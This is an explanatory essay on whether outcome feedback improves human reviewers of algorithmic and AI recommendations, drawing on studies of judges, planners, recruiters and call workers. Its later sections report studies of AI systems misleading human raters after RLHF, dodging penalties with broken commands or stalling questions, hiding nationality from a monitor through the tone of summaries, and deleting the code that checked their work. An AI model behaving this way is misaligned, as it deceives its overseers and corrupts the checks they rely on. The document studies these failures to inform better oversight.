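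In three of the four companies, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help more, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Planners were also too optimistic. Upward adjustments were much less likely to improve a forecast than downward ones, and more often went in the wrong direction. An earlier paper from the same project, *Producing more efficient demand forecasts* (2006), found that planners made much better use of bad news about demand than of good news. These are averages for whole companies, so they don't show how many individual planners improved on the computer's forecasts.

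A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created an unusual chance to see whether child-welfare workers could catch an algorithm's mistakes. Call workers there decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse a social worker should investigate. A tool gives each case a risk score from 1 to 20, based on county records. If it predicts an especially high risk that a child will have to leave home, the call worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against an investigation. For a time, the fault replaced some of the tool's inputs with zeros, so some of the scores were wrong.

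*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores for 11,802 cases. When the tool showed a score between 11 and 15, call workers sent almost 60% of the cases for investigation if the correct score was higher than the one shown, compared with about 30% of the others. The results suggest that they were right to do so, since more than half of the investigations in the first group led the county to offer the family services, compared with 15% in the second.

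Call workers were less successful with false alarms. They overruled 43% of the flags the tool raised by mistake, compared with 34% of all flags. So they could tell mistaken flags from correct ones to some extent, even though overruling a flag took extra effort. But they still accepted most of the mistaken ones.

In a revised analysis, also titled *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022) warn that the fault did not affect cases at random. Among cases with the same correct score, call workers were more likely to investigate those shown with too low a score than those shown with the right one. If workers had only noticed the error and corrected for it, they should have investigated both groups at the same rate, so the affected cases were probably more worrying in some other way. Some of the workers' apparent skill at catching errors may therefore be an ordinary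 response to an alarming phone call.

Overruling a broken tool is also easier than outperforming a working one. The call workers could listen to the caller and open the same records that the tool had misread. A reviewer of AI proposals can similarly notice that a proposal relies on the wrong file or an outdated price without knowing how past proposals turned out. De-Arteaga and colleagues analysed the call workers as a group, so there is no figure for how many of them outperformed the tool.

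People may be better at catching errors in one direction than in the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study by Bushway and others in which Maryland judges received miscalculated sentencing recommendations. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but for violent offences they were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient.

### What the better decision-makers did differently

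The recruiters made better hires when they overruled the algorithm less often, because their exceptions were usually mistakes. The planners would probably have done better too if they had made only their large adjustments. A planner who cuts a forecast in half usually has a definite reason, while one who changes it by 2% may only be tinkering. An organisation could discourage tinkering by asking reviewers to write down a specific reason each time they overrule a recommendation.

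Judges who overruled the algorithm less often, though, were not clearly better. Angelova and colleagues divided the judges into a more skilled and a less skilled group. Defendants released by the more skilled group committed misconduct 1.5 percentage points less often than those the algorithm would have released, while defendants released by the less skilled group did so 3.5 points more often. The two groups overruled the algorithm about equally often and for defendants with similar scores and criminal records. With only 62 judges, however, the study could have missed a moderate benefit from overruling less often.

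The groups differed in how they used information that was in the judges' reports but not available to the algorithm. The less skilled judges were more likely than the skilled ones to detain people who had no telephone number or lived in another state, though neither fact was a strong predictor of risk. They were also more willing to release people for whom a court officer had noted aggravating circumstances, which did predict misconduct. In a survey of 28 of the judges, the skilled ones reported giving more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, and less to race.

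Some of the skilled judges' apparent success at predicting misconduct may have come from preventing it. They were 13 percentage points more likely to put released defendants under supervision and 9 points more likely to set conditions about drugs and alcohol, which may have kept some defendants out of trouble.

People seem to add to an algorithm by bringing extra information, though that information doesn't always lead to better decisions. Angelova and colleagues cite an experiment by Agarwal and others in which an AI's predictions made radiologists more accurate on average only when the radiologists also had information about the patient's background. An organisation might therefore ask what information its reviewers have that the AI lacks. If they have none, they would have to use the same information better than the AI does, and the skilled judges showed no sign of doing that.

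Years of experience did not predict which judges were skilled. Former police officers were less likely to be in the skilled group, and no other background predicted skill. The differences between judges also lasted. A judge whose results were one point worse than another's in the first half of the period was, on average, about 0.7 points worse in the second half, so if the weaker judges were learning on the job, they were not catching up quickly.

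Public pressure did not help either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote and returned to normal soon afterwards, but misconduct rates hardly changed.

### Did the outcomes reach the people who decided?

The four jobs differ in how well they meet the conditions for learning from experience.

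| | When the result appears | Who is likely to see it | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bail judges | Before the criminal case ends | Often a different judge | What detained defendants would have done |
| Planners | When the sales figures come in | The planner | Nothing, if the company keeps the computer's original forecast |
| Recruiters | Within 99 days for half of the workers who left | The worker's supervisor | How long most rejected applicants would have stayed |
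| Call workers | After an investigation | The social worker who visits the family | What an investigation would have found in the other cases |

The recruiters' work was in some ways well suited to learning. The test ratings predicted how long people stayed, and the results came quickly and in large numbers. However, recruiters generally did not supervise the people they hired. Some had targets, such as the share of hires who stayed for 90 days, and may have known their overall results, but they couldn't tell from a monthly percentage which exceptions had gone wrong.

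The benefit of the test seemed to grow in the months after firms introduced it, and Hoffman and colleagues suggest that recruiters may have needed time to learn how to use it. But the later figures come from few locations, and recruiters could have learned to trust the test from colleagues or training instead of from results. Hoffman and colleagues recommend giving recruiters more feedback on the quality of their hires.

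The judges probably got the most misleading feedback of the four groups. They sometimes saw a defendant who had been free before trial and was now under arrest for a serious violent crime. Usually another judge had released that person, so the case was little evidence about the hearing judge's own decisions. Yet after such a case, the less skilled judges' release rate for unrelated defendants was 5.6 percentage points lower over the next four shifts. The skilled judges did not react measurably. Across all the judges, the extra caution did not noticeably reduce the misconduct rate among the people they released.

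An organisation could easily create the same problem by sending every reviewer an alert whenever an approved proposal fails badly. Reviewers might then become too strict for a few days without getting better at choosing which proposals to reject.

Of the four groups, planners work in conditions closest to a kind learning environment, because every forecast gets a result, whatever the planner decides. They are also the only group that clearly improved on a working algorithm. But one group is not enough to show that feedback was the reason, especially as planners often know about events missing from the algorithm's data. Planners also remained too optimistic despite all the sales figures, perhaps because they were not trying only to be accurate. A planner may get more blame for empty shelves than for spare stock.

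Planners can also misread their own results unless they see the computer's forecast again. Suppose the computer predicts sales of 100, the planner raises this to 130, and the company sells 110. The planner was right that sales would be higher, and might think the adjustment helped. But the planner's forecast was off by 20 and the computer's by only 10, so the adjustment made the forecast worse. If the company had sold 118, the planner would have been off by 12 and the computer by 18. The planner needs to compare both forecasts with actual sales to learn when an adjustment is worth making.

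Even when call workers learn the result of a case, it may measure the wrong thing. De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, point out that the county's tool predicts whether a child will have to leave home, while the call worker wants to know whether the child is at risk. Some children are in danger but can stay at home if the family gets help. A call worker who sends such a case for investigation has made a good decision, but a record of removals would count it as a false alarm. The visit may also make the child safer, which would hide the danger that justified it. Similarly, an organisation that logs only crashes would be unfair to a reviewer who rejects a software change because nobody will be able to maintain it.

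In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers disregarded scores in the middle of the range. This finding doesn't show whether their decisions turned out well.

The breast screening and software project records described earlier can't yet support a comparison like the one with the bail judges, because most of the rejected AI proposals have no known outcome.

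The poor results of the judges and recruiters are weak evidence against using outcome records, because neither group seems to have had a good one. The results are better evidence that years of experience can't replace such a record. Angelova and colleagues suggest regularly telling judges about the characteristics of released defendants who went on to commit misconduct, particularly those the algorithm doesn't use. Judges would also need the same facts about defendants who stayed out of trouble, just as a review of failed proposals has to include successful ones.

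## How can one tell whether a record is improving its reviewers?

An organisation that shows reviewers the outcomes of AI proposals can tell whether the reviewers' decisions are improving only if it logs the right information from the start. That includes each reviewer's opinion before the result is known, because nobody can reliably reconstruct it afterwards.

### What each entry needs

| Part of the entry | What goes wrong without it |
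|---|---|
| Stated probability of failure | Nobody can separate calibration from discrimination |
| Reasons | An evaluator has to guess what the reviewer noticed |
| Version of the AI | A better AI looks like a better reviewer |
| Decision and its date | Extra caution looks like extra skill |
| Failure criterion and time limit, set in advance | People can redefine failure after they see the results |
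| Date of the outcome | Recent approvals look safer than old ones |

The model version matters more than it used to. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues explain in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* how the software company Cursor retrains its coding model on users' responses and releases a new version as often as every five hours. At that pace, a failure that surfaces six months after approval could come from a version hundreds of releases old.

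Changing the definition of failure can affect the measured failure rate more than any real change in the reviewers. In the data from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, 22.9% of merges failed under the loose definition and 4.5% under the strict one, so switching from the loose to the strict definition halfway through the year would make failures seem to drop by 80%.

The log also needs an entry for every proposal, including those that are neither approved nor rejected. Cursor at first discarded cases in which its model had issued an invalid command, and the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. If the log counts only approvals and rejections, a human reviewer could similarly avoid difficult proposals by sending them back for clarification.

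### Why a falling failure rate proves little

Suppose the reviewer in the earlier example starts to receive outcome feedback, and the failure rate among approvals then falls from 3.2% to below 2%. Several different changes could have caused this:

| What changed | Approved (of 1,000) | Failed | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 930 | 30 | 3.2% |
| The AI makes half as many bad proposals | 939 | 15 | 1.6% |
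| The reviewer is more cautious | 775 | 15 | 1.9% |
| The reviewer discriminates better | 930 | 15 | 1.6% |

The drop in approvals identifies the cautious reviewer. But it would be very hard to tell a better AI from a better reviewer from approvals, because their rows are almost identical.

Even knowing the outcome of every rejected proposal wouldn't show whether the record is improving the reviewer. If the AI makes as many bad proposals as before but its mistakes become more obvious, a reviewer who has learned nothing could produce the results in the last row. The organisation can reduce this problem by having the reviewer rate old proposals with known outcomes, one random set before the feedback and another after it. Then any improvement can't be due to easier cases, though it could still come from ordinary practice.

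Luck can also make retraining look effective if the organisation retrains people after a bad month. If 20 equally good reviewers each approve 930 proposals a month and average 30 failures, about three of them will have 36 or more failures in any given month, and those three will average 38 or 39. The next month they will average about 30, a fall of about 22%, whether or not they were retrained.

The remedy for all these problems is a comparison group that works with the same AI over the same period but doesn't get the feedback.

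### Effects that change with exposure

A simple comparison of two groups can still miss changes in people's behaviour as they get used to a system. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 trials of algorithmic advice and found that only 51 had examined such changes, although every trial exposed some people to the algorithm more than once. The count is approximate because an AI tool did the screening and the first reading, and one person then corrected its answers on this point for 36 trials.

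Wang and Baiocchi define four effects, which are easiest to see in an example. Here some people have an AI's help in a given month and others don't, and the results are invented:

| Group | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Right decisions in month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Help | Help | Help | 73% |
| Starts in month 3 | None | None | Help | 76% |
| Stops in month 3 | Help | Help | None | 66% |
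| Never | None | None | None | 70% |

- The global effect compares people who have always had help with people who never have. Here it is +3 percentage points.
- The immediate effect compares people who get help for the first time with people who never have. Here it is +6 points.
- The habituation effect compares people who have always had help with those who are getting it for the first time. Here it is −3 points.
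- The skilling effect compares people who have just lost the help with people who never had it. Here it is −4 points, which suggests that relying on the AI has made them worse at the task.

The global effect is the sum of the immediate and habituation effects. If a trial's report gave only the global effect of +3, readers would not learn that the benefit had halved since people first got the help, or that people now do worse without it.

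Wang and Baiocchi propose a "stepped double wedge" to measure all four throughout a trial. This design randomly assigns some people to always have help, some to never have it, and the rest to start or stop on different dates. People due to start count as "never" until they do, and people due to stop count as "always" until they do.

About a fifth of the trials in the review instead randomised each decision, so that the same person had help on some cases and not on others. This design can give the wrong answer when the effects of exposure build up. Suppose that people who always have help come to agree with the AI 20 percentage points more often, whether or not it is right, and that it is right 80% of the time on yes-or-no questions. The extra agreement raises their accuracy by 12 points. People who get help on a random half of their cases build up only half the extra agreement, so a long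 trial would underestimate the benefit by six points.

The double wedge avoids this bias, but it needs many people because it spreads them over many groups. Wang and Baiocchi ran simulations in which people came to agree with the AI more over time. The double wedge needed about 175 decision-makers when this change was strong, and about 3,700 when it was weak, to estimate the average global effect more accurately than randomising each decision did. The median trial in their review had 89 decision-makers. An organisation that has ten reviewers and cares only about the global effect would do better to put half of them in each of two permanent groups.

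### A trial of outcome feedback

In those trials the treatment is the AI's help. To test an outcome record, an organisation would instead let every reviewer keep the AI and randomise who sees the outcomes. It would log outcomes for everyone, but some reviewers would get a monthly report from the start, some would never get one, and others would start or stop getting one partway through.

The four effects measure different aspects of learning. The immediate effect is what the first report does, and the habituation effect is what the earlier reports add. The skilling effect is any improvement that remains after the reports stop, and it is the closest of the four to what we normally call learning. If the improvement disappears when the reports stop, the reports were probably working as a reminder.

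The organisation should measure each effect separately for calibration and discrimination. In the 1980 training experiments, nearly all the gain in calibration came immediately after the first round of feedback, so we might expect a large immediate effect on calibration and little habituation. If reviewers also learn from individual cases which features go with failure, their discrimination should keep improving as they see more cases.

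The trial's main measure needs cases whose outcomes can be observed whatever the reviewer decides, such as inserted test cases or a random share of rejected proposals. Otherwise the reports could change which outcomes there are to measure. The sample sizes needed for rare failures apply here too.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends logging what people actually saw, giving every group the same screens apart from the treatment, and hiding from graders which group produced the work. The log matters because reviewers may hear about a failure from a colleague or never open the report. The organisation should still compare the groups as it assigned them, because people who read their reports are probably more conscientious to begin with. If reviewers often talk to each other, the organisation can randomise whole teams.

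The method assumes that the AI doesn't change during the trial, which is the hardest condition to meet. If everyone gets each new version at the same time, a comparison within one month is still fair. But the habituation effect is hard to interpret, because a reviewer with six months of reports has learned partly about versions that no longer exist. An effect of zero could mean that the reviewer learned nothing or that what they learned is out of date.

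Retraining the AI on reviewers' decisions creates a further problem, because feedback that changes one group's approvals will also change the AI that the comparison group reviews. Freezing the AI during the trial would solve both problems, but few companies will want to do that for a year. It is more realistic to give all groups the same archived proposals from one version of the AI at regular intervals.

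A smaller organisation could repeatedly randomise whether each reviewer gets feedback. *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills* (2026) describes such a trial in a psychotherapy class, where a system chose at random after every practice session whether the student got AI feedback and which of two kinds of reflection they did. This design gives many comparisons per person, but it mainly measures immediate effects. A reviewer who gets feedback on Monday and none on Tuesday will still have Monday's learning on Tuesday, so the design would understate lasting learning.

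### Correcting the numbers instead of the reviewer

A trial should also test whether training is the best use of the record. In the running example, replacing the stated 2% and 10% with the observed 1.25% and 15.4% eliminates the calibration error without training anyone, though it leaves discrimination unchanged.

Whether the correction changes any decisions depends on the threshold. At 2.4% or 20% it changes none. But suppose a success gains B and a failure loses 60B, which puts the threshold at 1.6%. The 800 safer proposals would be rejected at the stated failure rate of 2% but approved at the corrected rate of 1.25%, for a net gain of 190B. If a failure loses only 7B, the threshold is 12.5%, and the correction stops the 130 riskier proposals, which would have lost a net 30B.

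*Probabilistic Recalibration of Forecasts* (2019) shows how to use the past record alone to estimate how much a correction will help. Confidence in the correction grows with the square root of the record's size, so a record four times as long gives twice the confidence. The organisation should fit the correction on older approvals, test it on newer ones, and refit it when the AI changes.

Correction and training can also interfere with each other. Suppose a correction raises the odds of failure so that a reviewer's 10% becomes 15.4%. If feedback then teaches the reviewer to write 15.4%, the same proportional increase in the odds will turn that estimate into 23%. The log should therefore keep the reviewer's original number alongside the corrected one.

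Correcting ratings takes almost no effort, so trained reviewers' ratings have to be better than the corrected ratings of untrained reviewers. A course that only improves calibration will probably fail this test.

### Choosing and weighting reviewers

An organisation can also improve discrimination without training its reviewers if it uses the record to decide who reviews what. The Good Judgment Project did this when it put its top forecasters into elite teams.

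Ranking reviewers by their failures can reward luck. Among the 20 equally good reviewers above, the luckiest in a given month would have about 20 failures instead of the average 30, and would look a third better. An organisation can guard against this by ranking reviewers on one part of the record and checking whether the ranking holds on another. Once it gives the best reviewers the hardest proposals, their failure rates may rise above everyone else's, so it will need to compare reviewers on test cases of equal difficulty.

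When two people rate each proposal, the organisation can give more weight to the more accurate reviewer. Suppose one reviewer's ratings typically miss the true risk by one percentage point and the other's by two, and their errors are unrelated. A plain average typically misses by 1.1 points, which is worse than using the better reviewer alone. Giving the better reviewer four times the weight reduces that to 0.9. But the organisation has to estimate these weights from the record, and with few failures it could easily favour the wrong person, so a plain average is safer until the record is long.

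### Training the AI on later outcomes

The organisation could also use the record to train the AI. Developers often train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate answers and training makes highly rated kinds of answer more common. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) criticises current methods for relying heavily on such immediate reactions.

Training an AI on human approval can make the reviewer's job harder. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had people judge a model's answers before and after this kind of training, with three minutes for a question about a long text and ten for a program. After training, people approved programs 14.3 percentage points more often, although the programs were barely more likely to be correct. They also approved incorrect programs 18.3 points more often. If an organisation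 trained its AI on approvals, its reviewers' discrimination might therefore fall even though the reviewers hadn't changed.

Coding companies have started to measure what happens to code after users accept it. GitHub's *The road to better completions* explains that GitHub originally aimed for the highest possible acceptance rate for its Copilot assistant, which could favour short and simple suggestions. GitHub now also counts how much of the accepted code people keep. Cursor also tracks whether its model's edits stay in the code. Whether code is kept is a better sign of its quality than whether it was approved, but code with a security hole can also be kept for years.

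Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, went further and collected ratings after the outcome. Their chatbots advised shoppers on products whose features the shoppers couldn't see. One chatbot learned from ratings given straight after the conversation, and the other from ratings given once the buyer had found out whether the product met their needs. In training, other AI models played the shoppers and simulated the results. Then 200 real people tried the chatbots:

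| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Value of the purchase (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

In the shopping study, people liked both chatbots about equally at first, so immediate approval could not show which was better. A chatbot can win a high rating by falsely saying that a television has the right resolution, but the false claim stops helping once the buyer has seen the television. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) likewise found that people's first ratings of an AI's guidance often didn't match what they thought later. The shopping study covered only ten scenarios, each with a clear result, and a software change that fails two years later is much harder to judge.

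Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, argue against training on outcomes and reply directly to Liang and colleagues. In one experiment, an AI summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then made a decision from the summary alone. Nationality perfectly predicted the right answer in the artificial data. When trained on the final result, the AI began to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and a monitor that looked for mentions of nationality didn't detect this.

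The hiding stopped when Farquhar and colleagues rewarded each step separately, so that a summary earned nothing from the later decision. It returned when they scored each summary by the quality of the decision a fixed copy of the AI then made. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer, not on what happens afterwards. They accept that this may reduce performance and doesn't stop an AI from flattering people in a single answer, and they don't recommend it for today's systems.

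How far an outcome record can be trusted depends largely on whether the AI can influence the measurement. Screening software can hardly affect whether a woman receives a cancer diagnosis two years later, but a coding agent can affect its own tests. *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair* (2025) reports that an agent's success rate rose to 65% with longer training because the agent removed the code that checked its work. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) points out that even tests nobody has tampered with can miss a lot, because a repair that only hides a bug's symptoms can pass the same tests as one that fixes the cause.

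Forecasting avoids most of this problem, since a forecast rarely changes the event. Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (*Future-as-Label*, 2026) trained a language model on 5,120 questions about news events, scoring its forecasts with the logarithmic score once the answers were known. On 293 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, its Brier score improved from 0.247 to 0.179 (lower is better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25). Its average calibration error fell from 22 to 10 percentage points. *FutureWorld* (2026) reports similar gains for three AI agents that made live predictions and learned from the results as they arrived. An organisation could train a similar model to estimate the risk of each proposal and show the estimate to the reviewer, though rejected proposals would provide no outcomes for the model to learn from.

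Learning to act on delayed outcomes seems harder. In *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences*, Bansal, Schilbe and Barnes (2026) had AI models run a simulated food wholesaler for 90 days. Some customers gradually ordered less if they received too little. In 69 of the 323 runs with such customers, the models linked the falling orders to their own short deliveries, but in only 12 did they protect all the customers within three days of noticing. After the researchers trained a smaller model on records that connected decisions with their later effects, the share of its runs that lost over $10,000 fell from 25% to 8%. Its average profit rose by $1,489, but the standard error was $1,133, so this could be chance.

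Reviewers may also notice a risk without acting on it. A reviewer could learn to rate payment changes as riskier and still approve them all, which is another reason to log the stated probability and the decision separately.
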